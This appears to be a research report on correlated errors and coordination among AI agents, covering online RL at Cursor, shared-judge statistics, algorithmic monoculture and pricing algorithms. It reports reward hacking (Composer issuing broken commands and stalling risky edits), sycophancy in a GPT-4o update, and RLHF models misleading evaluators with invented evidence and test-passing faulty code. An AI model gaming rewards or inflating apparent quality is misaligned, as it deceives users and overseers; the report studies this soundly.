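Some companies already train a shared model on users' reactions. Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how accepted and rejected suggestions train the model. In their simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is p − 0.25, so the model maximizes its average reward by making suggestions only when p is above 0.25.

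The model trained in this way had a 28% higher acceptance rate than its predecessor but made 21% fewer suggestions, so users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (1.28 × 0.79 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from interrupting people less. In Lalmohammed's welfare formula, this would appear as a smaller efficiency penalty, since people spend effort on outputs that they reject. An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a model's suggestions got better or the model got better at choosing when to make them.

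Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In a comparison between versions, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

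Composer also learned two bad habits in training. Examples with an invalid command to a software tool didn't count towards its score, so it learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the scoring. The company argues that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulated test, because people with work to finish complain. That is plausible for broken commands, which a programmer can see have failed, but less plausible for the forecast that leaves out returns.

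Users may even prefer the faulty version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the chatbot model GPT-4o that made it flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. Among other changes, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The company finished the rollout on a Friday in April 2025 and began withdrawing the update the following Monday. The withdrawal took about 24 hours. Because users shared one model, the fault and the fix spread at nearly the same speed.

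### Letting the best AI agents do the work

Coordination could also help people. The simulation assigns people to AI agents at random, so a person is as likely to get one of the least reliable agents as one of the most reliable. If the agents coordinated, the 100 with the strongest signals could take all the reviews while the other 400 took none.

Signal strength starts out evenly spread between 0.8 and 1.2. The top fifth of agents have strengths between 1.12 and 1.20, so the average rises from 1.00 to 1.16. Average trust is 0.75, and utility includes trust times signal strength, so average utility rises by 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.12. Approvals rise from 60 to about 67 per step.

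Choosing AI agents for the simplicity of their outputs works better than choosing them for reliability. If the 100 agents with the simplest outputs take the reviews, average complexity falls from 1.15 to 0.87, which reduces people's effort by 0.19.

| Who takes the reviews | Gain in average utility | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Random AI agents | 0 | −0.29 |
| The 100 with the strongest signals | 0.12 | −0.17 |
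| The 100 with the simplest outputs | 0.19 | −0.10 |
| The 100 with the best combination | 0.23 | −0.06 |

Even with the best selection, the average output is not quite worth the effort at the start, and people's trust has to grow before it becomes worthwhile. The ranking also depends on the starting ranges, in which complexity varies more than reliability.

The AI agents could also send the most reliable of the chosen agents to the most trusting people. Each person's benefit is their trust times their agent's signal strength, so this sorting raises average utility. The gain is only about 0.003 for the strongest 100 agents, because they are so similar, while the variance of the benefit across people rises by a fifth. Sorting 100 randomly chosen agents adds about 0.017 and nearly doubles the variance. In both cases, the people who initially trusted AI least get the least reliable of the chosen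 agents.

The 400 idle agents would also stop learning. Each of the chosen agents would come up for review 150 times in a run instead of about 30, so its signal strength would rise about five times as fast. After a while, the 400 would be poor substitutes if something went wrong with the 100. If the strongest agents run on the same model, choosing them also makes shared mistakes more likely, a risk that doesn't show up in average utility.

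An AI agent in the simulation loses nothing by stepping aside, because the agents have no objectives. If each agent worked for a firm that earned money from approvals, 400 firms would have to accept earning nothing, and they would presumably want either compensation or a common owner.

The arrangement also requires someone to know which AI agents are reliable. Selecting agents by a measure that correlates at 0.5 with true signal strength would achieve only about half the gain, or 0.06. If the agents report their own reliability, those that exaggerate will be chosen.

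### Exaggerating quality together

The simulation uses a single number, S, for both how reliable an output is and how reliable it appears to its reviewer. To allow for exaggeration, we need a true signal, S, and a displayed signal, S + m, where m is the amount of inflation. People decide based on the displayed signal, but their benefit depends on the true one.

In the average interaction, inflation raises the approval score by (T + γ)·m, or 1.75m, because it increases both the utility that the person expects and the bonus for signal strength. The next table includes only the first term of Lalmohammed's welfare formula, the total utility of approved outputs. The third column uses the displayed signal, and the last column uses the true one.

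| Inflation (m) | Approvals per 100 reviews | Apparent welfare | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −17.5 | −17.5 |
| 0.1 | 64 | −13.8 | −18.7 |
| 0.3 | 72 | −4.6 | −20.9 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 6.7 | −22.7 |

People accept more and more outputs that aren't worth the trouble, but an observer who saw only displayed quality would conclude that an unprofitable system had become useful.

True welfare falls in this table because the average output is worth less than it costs. If the outputs were worthwhile but people were too wary to accept them, inflation would get more good outputs approved and true welfare would rise. A company might sincerely defend its exaggerations this way. The table also covers only one step. Over time, the extra approvals would build trust, which Lalmohammed's formula counts as a benefit even when it comes from misleading people.

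Training can make a model's outputs look better than they are, even if nobody intends it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training a model to produce answers people rate highly. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each computer program. After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, depending on the set-up, but the share that were correct barely changed. In one question-answering set-up, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65%.

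The models did this in ways a hurried reader would miss. On the reading task, they supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, people usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, and the researchers had designed the training to reward passing the two simplest. The trained model wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people came up with, and its code was harder to read. These models were small by today's standards, and people without a time limit would have caught more of the errors. Neither model had coordinated with anything, so if hundreds of AI agents ran on a model trained this way, each agent's displayed quality would be inflated even without any agreement between them.

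#### Why people need a choice

Independent action doesn't keep the AI agents honest in Lalmohammed's simulation, because the program assigns each person an agent. An honest agent can't win people over from agents that exaggerate, so it gains nothing from its honesty. An agent that exaggerates gains approvals whether or not the other 499 do the same, so it doesn't need an agreement with them. Independent action could discourage exaggeration only if people could choose between agents.

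If each person could compare five randomly chosen AI agents and take the most reliable, the average signal strength of the chosen agents would be 1.13, close to the 1.16 that joint assignment achieves, and the agents wouldn't have to coordinate. People would need a low-effort way to compare agents, such as a published track record, because reading four more outputs would require about 3.6 in effort from each person, far more than the gain of 0.10.

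Choice doesn't help much if people can see only displayed quality. If all the AI agents exaggerate by the same amount, their ranking stays correct and people still pick the best of the five, although they approve too often. If half of the agents inflate their signals by 0.4 and the rest are honest, even the worst exaggerating agent looks at least as good as the best honest one. People then choose an exaggerating agent 97% of the time, and the average true signal of the chosen agents falls from 1.13 to 1.08.

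The experiments in *Moloch's Bargain* resemble this second case. A simulated audience chose between two messages, such as two sales pitches for the same product, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. The audience could not find out afterwards whether a claim was true, so it could not reward honesty. In sales, one model's rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% of pitches under the first of two training methods, and another's rose from 2.28% to 2.60% under the second. These changes are small in absolute terms, and one of the models spread less disinformation on social media after training. Real people also chose the trained model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

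People therefore need some information about how an agent has behaved, as well as a choice of agents. Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2012), in *Competition fosters trust*, tested the two together in a trust game, in which one player decides whether to trust another who can exploit that trust. When the second players were anonymous, there was little trust and little reason for it. When they were identifiable and could build a reputation, efficiency quadrupled but reached only a third of the best possible level. Giving people everybody's complete history had no further effect. Competition combined with minimal information almost eliminated the trust problem.

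An agreement between AI agents starts to affect outcomes once people can compare agents and switch between them. An agent that shows its true quality can then attract people whom other agents have disappointed, so agents can keep exaggerating without losing people only if all of them do. To study collusion over quality with this simulation, a researcher would have to let people choose between agents, let them discover an agent's true quality after approving, and add a payoff that gives each agent a reason to compete.

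The table below collects this report's calculations for the four channels.

| Channel | Effect on approvals | Effect on welfare | What a researcher would have to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mistakes | The average stays at 60 per step, while the standard deviation rises from 4.9 to 16 (ρ = 0.1) or 31 (ρ = 0.39) | Average utility is unchanged, but the equity penalty shrinks, so measured welfare rises | The correlation between approvals of different agents' work, and how trust responds to rejections |
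| Shared learning | They rise faster, with signal strength growing six times as fast if 1% of each lesson carries over | It rises sooner if people approve good work, but faults that people approve reach every agent | How far feedback to one agent changes the others, and how often approved work is faulty |
| Joint assignment | They rise from 60 to 67 per step if the most reliable agents take the reviews | Average utility rises by 0.12, while sorting by trust adds at most 0.02 and widens inequality | Each agent's true reliability and complexity, and which people get which agents |
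| Joint inflation | They rise from 60 to 72 per step with inflation of 0.3 | True welfare falls from −17.5 to −20.9, while apparent welfare rises to −4.6 | The quality of approved and rejected work, as judged by somebody other than the approver |

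## Shared errors and why many agents can count as few

The correlation that made approvals swing from step to step also limits the benefit of consulting more AI agents. A short calculation gives the number of independent agents that a correlated group is equivalent to.

### The effective number of agents

Suppose k AI agents each estimate the value of the same house. Each agent's error has a shared part and a private part. The shared part might come from an outdated article about the neighbourhood that was in all their training data, and the private part from a detail that one agent misread. Suppose also that each error has variance σ², and that a fraction ρ of that variance comes from the shared part. The private parts are unrelated, so the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ.

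Averaging the k estimates does nothing to the shared part, whose variance stays at ρσ². The private parts partly cancel, which reduces their variance to (1 − ρ)σ²/k. The error of the average therefore has a variance of

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k = σ²·[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k.

If n agents were fully independent, the variance of their average error would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of independent agents:

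n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Correlation (ρ) | 3 agents | 9 agents | 100 agents | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of agents' errors, which has little effect with only two agents, means that 100 agents provide about as much information as nine independent ones. Survey statisticians use the same formula, which comes from Leslie Kish, to account for similar answers from people in the same village.

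The formula covers only the scatter of the errors. If all the agents also tend to overvalue houses, their average has a further error that adding agents does not reduce. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives the expected squared error as b² + σ²/n, where b is the common bias.

One study tested teams of up to 30 agents on 13 fairly small models, with every agent in a team running on the same model. In one task, agents gave rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. A single agent came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 31.6% of the time, and the average of 30 agents' estimates did so 33.4% of the time. The model's bias on each question accounted for about 87% of the squared error, so averaging could reduce only the remaining 13%. On 57.3% of the questions, at least one of the 30 agents was within a factor of ten, but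 averaging doesn't identify which one.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli applied the formula to a panel of nine language models from seven families (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek). In the main task, each model had to say whether the first of two sentences implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had already labelled every item, and Kohli used their majority answer as the answer key. He drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets.

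On the main dataset, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.07 to 2.31. The first five models provided 90% of that total.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. To estimate how well independent judges would have done, Kohli simulated votes that kept each model's pattern of mistakes at three levels of item difficulty but removed the links between different models' mistakes. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time.

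The models tended to make errors on the same items. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to miss fewer than one item. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, including 29 on which that answer was wrong. A user who trusted unanimous answers would have been wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

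| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dataset | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Same task, different sentences | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Nobody knows in advance which model will be best, so the last column isn't quite a fair alternative to the panel. But a panel of independent judges would have easily beaten even the best model.

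Rewording the question or reversing the order of the labels hardly changed the result. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Using models from different suppliers didn't help much either. Models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of only the best model from each family was worth 1.93 votes.

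Kohli also estimated that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset, which by the formula implies a correlation between people of only about 0.08 to 0.16. But the comparison favours people, because the same annotators supplied the answer key. If most of them misread a sentence, their misreading becomes the correct answer, and nine models that read it properly are all marked wrong.

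### The same pattern across hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers far more than nine models, so its results are less likely to reflect an unlucky selection. One of its datasets contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and another contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. When two models in the second dataset were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the first dataset, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

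Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining ones may be common to all of them. Shared errors also undermine the practice of having one model mark another's work, because the marker accepts any wrong answer it would have given itself. In these data, markers overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

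Forecasting also provides evidence of shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events with known outcomes. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro compares that correlation with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The evidence for shared errors is less clear than the 0.77 figure suggests.

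Part of that correlation arises because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is either 1 or 0. Two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even if they work independently, because they face the same outcomes. So 0.77 overstates how much the models have in common, and a human range taken from other research is not a safe comparison.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' biases. An online community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers on 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. No clear influence remained after Spiro accounted for both moving towards the truth. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The community also consisted of experienced forecasters who were far more accurate than the models, and less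 expert users may well copy the models more.

### Committees that approve or reject

An organisation that finds AI agents unreliable might have several of them vote on whether to approve each proposal. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 such votes from 28 language models. The models checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and statements that might be popular misconceptions.

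In their theory, each agent forms a hidden score for a proposal and approves it if the score is above a threshold. The score has a shared part and a private part, like the errors in the house example. The correlation between hidden scores is usually higher than the correlation between the resulting yes-or-no votes, so it shouldn't be used in the effective-number formula. The hidden-score correlation averaged about 0.6 between models from different families. Its median was 1.00 between repeated answers from one model, and taking the majority of three such answers brought almost no benefit.

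If each agent is right 80% of the time and the correlation between agents is 0.6, the majority of even an infinitely large committee is wrong about 14% of the time. If the agents were independent, that error rate would approach zero as the committee grew.

Requiring unanimity doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each of five agents approves a bad proposal 25% of the time. All five approve it in 0.1% of cases if they are independent, but in about 5% if their scores have a correlation of 0.6. Unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence of quality than a divided vote, if the agents' judgements are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

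Li and Hai's remedy is to set the number of approvals required according to the correlation and how serious each kind of mistake is. They estimated correlations on half of the items and tested the rules on the other half. Simple majority voting had a loss of 60.25, on a scale that weighs wrong approvals against wrong rejections. Choosing the threshold by the seriousness of each mistake, but assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for correlation as well reduced it to 50.77. Most of the gain therefore came from considering how serious the mistakes were, although accounting for correlation changed the threshold in 41% of cases.

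### Rejected by everybody

Shared errors also change how mistakes are distributed among applicants. Suppose 100,000 people who all deserve a loan apply to the same five lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 20% of them. Together the lenders make 100,000 wrongful rejections, whether or not their errors are related. If the errors are independent, all five lenders reject 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of applicants, which leaves about 32 people without a loan. If the lenders share one model, they all reject the same 20,000 people.

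Errors that are only partly correlated still do harm. If the five lenders make one common decision 39% of the time and decide independently otherwise, the correlation between their errors is 0.39, and about 7.8% of deserving applicants get no loan.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* includes a similar simulation with real CVs. Each of 20 firms interviews the quarter of applicants that its language model ranks highest. If the firms ranked people at random and independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, which the measure doesn't take into account.

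In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object that this way of counting is misleading when the number of places is fixed. Once one firm hires its favourite candidate, the next firm can hire the runner-up, so rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by all. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

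A shared ranking also doesn't necessarily make a particular person more likely to be excluded. If three candidates compete for two jobs and every possible ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out, whether the jobs share a ranking or use separate ones. A given candidate comes last in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings, and misses out in 12 of the 36 possible combinations of separate rankings.

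Their argument holds for jobs and university places. It is weaker for loans or insurance, where a provider can accept everyone who meets its standard, and it doesn't apply to Lalmohammed's simulation, which has no limit on approvals. In those settings, shared errors do increase the number of people who get nothing.

### Why firms adopt a shared algorithm that leaves them worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that firms sharing an algorithm can hire weaker candidates, even when the number of jobs is fixed and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

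In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The two human evaluators are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Welfare is the total value of the people they hire.

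The payoffs below come from applying this model to three candidates worth 200, 100 and 0. Errors follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The human evaluators rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%.

| A firm's average payoff | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
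| Firm uses its own evaluator | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

A firm earns more with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and earn 123.6 each. They would each have earned 124.1 if both had used their own evaluators. Total welfare is highest, at about 251, if only one firm uses the algorithm. It is 248 if neither does and 247 if both do.

Two effects produce this result. When both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the algorithm's second choice instead of an independent judgment, so if the algorithm has overrated a weak candidate, one of the firms is very likely to hire that person. A firm that gets better rankings from the algorithm also takes good candidates away from its rival, which bears the loss.

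In the general proof, U(A, H) is the payoff of a firm that uses the algorithm against a rival with a human evaluator, and the other payoffs are written the same way. Suppose the algorithm's accuracy is such that a firm facing a rival with the algorithm earns the same with either method, so U(A, A) = U(H, A). A firm with a human evaluator does better against a less accurate rival, so U(H, A) < U(H, H). Therefore U(A, A) < U(H, H). If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer it, but both are still worse off than if they had both used human evaluators.

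The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example the loss is about 4%. If the algorithm is much more accurate than people, sharing it raises welfare. The result also depends on the pattern of errors. Sharing makes no difference under one standard model of ranking. Under another, with 15 candidates, the second firm does better by using the same ranking as the first.

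*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* shows that firms lose at most half of the best possible welfare when each chooses its own source of advice. In the equilibrium, no firm wants to switch sources. If at least half of the best arrangement's value comes from people whom other firms would already have hired in the equilibrium, then the equilibrium contains at least that value. Otherwise, more than half comes from people who would still be available. The firms could get at least that value by switching to the advice they use in the best arrangement, and since none wants to switch, they must already be doing at least as well.

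A loss of up to half is not small, but it is a worst case. The proof also requires that, for any two candidates, each source of advice is more likely to rank the better one higher. If advice can violate that condition without limit, for instance through a systematic bias against good candidates, the loss can also grow without limit.

Firms may also reduce the damage by responding strategically to the shared ranking instead of simply following it. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that this can improve welfare drastically. If every firm is pursuing the same top candidate, a firm can do better by approaching somebody further down the list.

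### Applicants who gain

So far, welfare has meant the quality of the people firms hire. Applicants care about which firm they join, and a shared algorithm can improve their outcomes on that measure. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled a large market in which applicants have their own favourite firms, and firms want the ablest applicants but see only a noisy score for each one. If the firms share an algorithm, they all see the same score for an applicant. Otherwise, each firm sees an independent score.

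When firms score applicants independently, an applicant needs only one firm to score them above the bar, so only their best score matters. The best of many scores is a much better guide to ability than a single score, provided that extreme errors are rare enough. With many firms, nearly all the jobs therefore go to the most able applicants, even though no firm can judge ability well and the firms don't exchange information.

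When firms share a score, more jobs go to the wrong people than with separate scores. But an applicant who clears the bar at one firm clears it at all of them and can choose. In Peng and Garg's model, everybody who gets a job under a shared algorithm gets their first choice. The number of jobs is the same either way, so applicants on average end up at firms they like better. An able applicant whom the algorithm underrates does badly, because every firm uses the same score.

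A shared algorithm also reduces the advantage of applying widely. When firms score applicants independently, each application is another chance at a job, which favours people who have the time and money to send many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested this in simulated markets with 60 CVs and 30 firms. When firms ranked applicants independently and at random, somebody who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as somebody who applied to one. When all the firms used the same language model, they were about twice as likely.

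The same simulations confirmed that applicants got jobs they preferred when firms shared a model. Firms did worst with a single shared model, as the theory predicts. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models were more correlated than a random selection, but their extra accuracy more than made up for the lost diversity.

### Selling at the same moment

Investors can harm one another by making the same choice even when none of them is mistaken. If many people withdraw from a mutual fund, it may have to sell assets cheaply, and those who stay bear much of the loss. An investor who expects a rush therefore has good reason to join it, although all of them would be better off if everybody stayed.

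In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a study for the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had several autonomous AI agents play investors deciding whether to withdraw. Agents that used Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning, coordinated closely but were prone to runs. Language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour varied more and was harder to predict.

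The agents decided separately in both cases, so separate decisions did not protect against a run. The results also show a drawback to varied behaviour, which makes it less likely that everybody sells at once but makes the market harder for a supervisor to anticipate. The experiment used a simplified game, so it shows that the type of AI can matter, but not how likely a run is in a real market.

The Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, is worried about trading agents that all respond in the same way to the same signal (The Next Web, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). A report from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025) proposes changes to the capital and liquid assets that institutions must hold, stronger circuit breakers (which halt trading when prices move too far), and labels on financial products that use AI. Circuit breakers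 work regardless of what causes a sell-off. Labels would help more if they identified the underlying model, because ten funds that use different models pose less of a herding risk than ten that use the same one.

### Too much agreement compared with what?

The agreement in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* is large compared with random guessing, partly because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Jo and colleagues used that paper's two sets of multiple-choice answers, with more models, and found that much of the excess agreement disappears once the baseline accounts for difficulty.

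The measured correlation also depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, these no longer seemed correlated. A question that all of OpenAI's models get wrong looks extremely hard if no other model has answered it, so shared errors are hardest to detect when every available model makes them. The correlation between OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies, some of which got such questions right.

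The shared errors remain despite the objection. In the dataset with hundreds of openly available models, Jo and colleagues found two clusters that matched who had built the models and what they had built them from, not skill at particular subjects. They conclude that this dataset shows some monoculture, but that nobody can yet tell whether the other one does.

Kohli's result is less exposed to this criticism because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each item, which the models' own failures can't affect. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between actual accuracy and the accuracy expected under independence on the main dataset, or 13.5% with a finer scale. But some items may be easy for people and hard for language models in general, and Kohli's method counts the resulting errors as dependence.

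The right baseline depends on the decision. The raw correlation is enough to predict how often a panel will fail, but a user deciding whether to pay for a different model needs to know how much of the correlation remains after allowing for question difficulty. If the questions are simply hard, another company's model will probably get them wrong too.

### What can be repaired

Better ways of combining the votes help little. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate models, and tried a standard method that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes. Of the methods that worked consistently, none closed more than 11% of the gap. Halving the correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would help much more, making nine judges worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2.

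Mixing models can help somewhat. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a team of five different small models beat each of its members at rough estimation. On questions with a single correct answer, mixed teams did better than their average member but no better than their strongest.

In hiring, Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining the firms' separate algorithms into one that every firm uses. The combined algorithm can do at least as well as the separate ones because it contains all their information. But rival firms would have to pool their systems, and Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical.

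A developer can also try to build diversity in from the start. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether someone with a single training set can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person, and the answer depends on why the models fail.

Some failures come from chance in training, such as the random numbers a model starts from. Training again with new random numbers can help a great deal with these. The paper proves this for stable training methods, meaning those where a fresh sample of data rarely changes the prediction for a given person if the random numbers stay fixed. If one model has a 5% chance of misjudging that person, and a fresh sample changes the prediction at most 1% of the time, the chance that five models trained with different random numbers all fail is at most 0.03%. This guarantee holds for at least 90% of the samples a developer might draw.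 But methods this stable need far more data than ordinary ones.

Splitting the data usually takes fewer resources. If five models each learn from a separate part, and each has a 20% chance of misjudging a person, all five misjudge the same person in 0.03% of cases, the same rate as for the independent lenders. Each part must be large enough to train an accurate model, so five models need about five times as much data as one. When the amount of data is fixed, training two models on separate halves can still produce fewer joint failures than using one model trained on all of it, even though each is less accurate.

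Neither method can supply information missing from the data. Suppose one deserving loan applicant in 1,000 has an unusual work history, and a shared dataset has 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that the dataset includes no such person. All the models may then reject these applicants, however many models there are and whatever random numbers they start from. Reducing that chance to 1% would require about 4,600 records.

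## Learning algorithms that ignore their rivals and still raise prices

If each pricing algorithm learns as though its rivals had no effect on it, the algorithms can all make the same error, even without the shared training data that can cause common errors in language models.

A pricing algorithm that ignores its rivals has far fewer values to learn, as was true of Claus and Boutilier's independent learners. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) cite an estimate that only 2.4% of sellers of popular products on Amazon used algorithms that considered competitors' prices. They simulate two competing sellers whose algorithms ignore each other.

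### Two sellers who each price as if alone

The two products are similar and cost nothing to make. In each period, a seller's sales are

0.48 − 0.9 × (its own price) + 0.6 × (its rival's price).

A seller that raises its price by 0.10 therefore loses 0.09 in sales, and its rival gains 0.06. The competitive price is 0.4. A single owner of both products would charge the monopoly price, which is 0.8.

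Neither seller's algorithm starts with this formula. Each is a multi-armed bandit, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The options here are 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00. After each period, the algorithm receives its own profit with some random noise added. It treats any effect of the rival's price as part of the noise.

Hansen and colleagues used a bandit called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". In its basic form, it gives each price a score,

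average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of the period and n is how often the algorithm has tried that price. It then charges the price with the highest score. The second term is large for prices with few trials, so the algorithm keeps returning to them. A true monopolist who used this method would eventually find the best price.

A version with only two prices, 0.4 and 0.8, is simple enough to follow by hand. These are a seller's profits per period, calculated from the sales formula:

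| Own price | Rival charges 0.4 | Rival charges 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.144 | 0.240 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.192 |

A price of 0.4 earns more than 0.8 whatever the rival charges, so a well-informed seller in a single round would choose it. But suppose there is no noise, and the first seller tries 0.8 and then 0.4, while the second tries them in the opposite order. Each seller has then earned nothing by charging 0.8 against a cheaper rival, and 0.240 by charging 0.4 against a more expensive one. Their records are now identical, and because UCB uses randomness only to break ties, both sellers choose the same price in the third period and in every later one.

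Both sellers choose 0.4 in the third period and each earns only 0.144, because this time the rival charges the low price too. In the fourth, the bonus for the less-tried price leads both to choose 0.8, and each earns 0.192. From then on, the sellers always charge the same price, so 0.8 always earns 0.192 and 0.4 always earns 0.144. As the early results matter less, 0.8 comes to look better. Hansen and colleagues prove that without noise, the share of periods in which either seller charges the low price falls towards zero, whichever order they start in.

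The sellers exchange no messages, and each pursues only its own profit and learns only from its own results. They also don't keep prices high by threatening to punish a rival's price cuts, as some algorithms do. But their prices are perfectly correlated from the third period on, so the prices are not statistically independent.

A manager who had to approve each price would see in the records that 0.8 had earned a third more than 0.4, and would find nothing wrong. The records would not show that a seller could earn even more by cutting its price while its rival stayed at 0.8. The best price would then be about 0.53, which earns 0.256.

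### Why demand looks less sensitive to price

Hansen and colleagues explain the mistake in an online appendix, using a simpler seller that fits a straight line to its past prices and sales. If the rival's price has moved independently, the line correctly shows sales falling by 0.9 for each unit increase in price. If the two prices have always moved together, the rival's increases have sent some customers back to the seller, so the line shows sales falling by only 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and customers appear much more loyal than they are.

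The best price on a line is its intercept divided by twice its slope. With perfectly correlated prices, that is 0.48 / (2 × 0.3) = 0.8, the monopoly price. With uncorrelated prices, the intercept also includes the average effect of the rival's price, and the sellers settle at 0.4. The same method gives the price for any correlation ρ, if both sellers' prices vary equally and have settled down:

price = 0.48 / (1.2 − 0.6ρ).

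A correlation of 0.5 gives a price of about 0.53, a third above the competitive one.

Hansen and colleagues call this intuition "almost correct". It takes the correlation as given, but in their simulations the algorithms produce it themselves. Also, UCB doesn't fit a line, but it makes the same mistake when it credits its own high price with profits that depended on the rival's price being high too.

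### What buyers lose

Welfare here is buyers' surplus (what the product is worth to them minus what they pay) plus the seller's profit. The figures below are this report's own calculations, per product and period.

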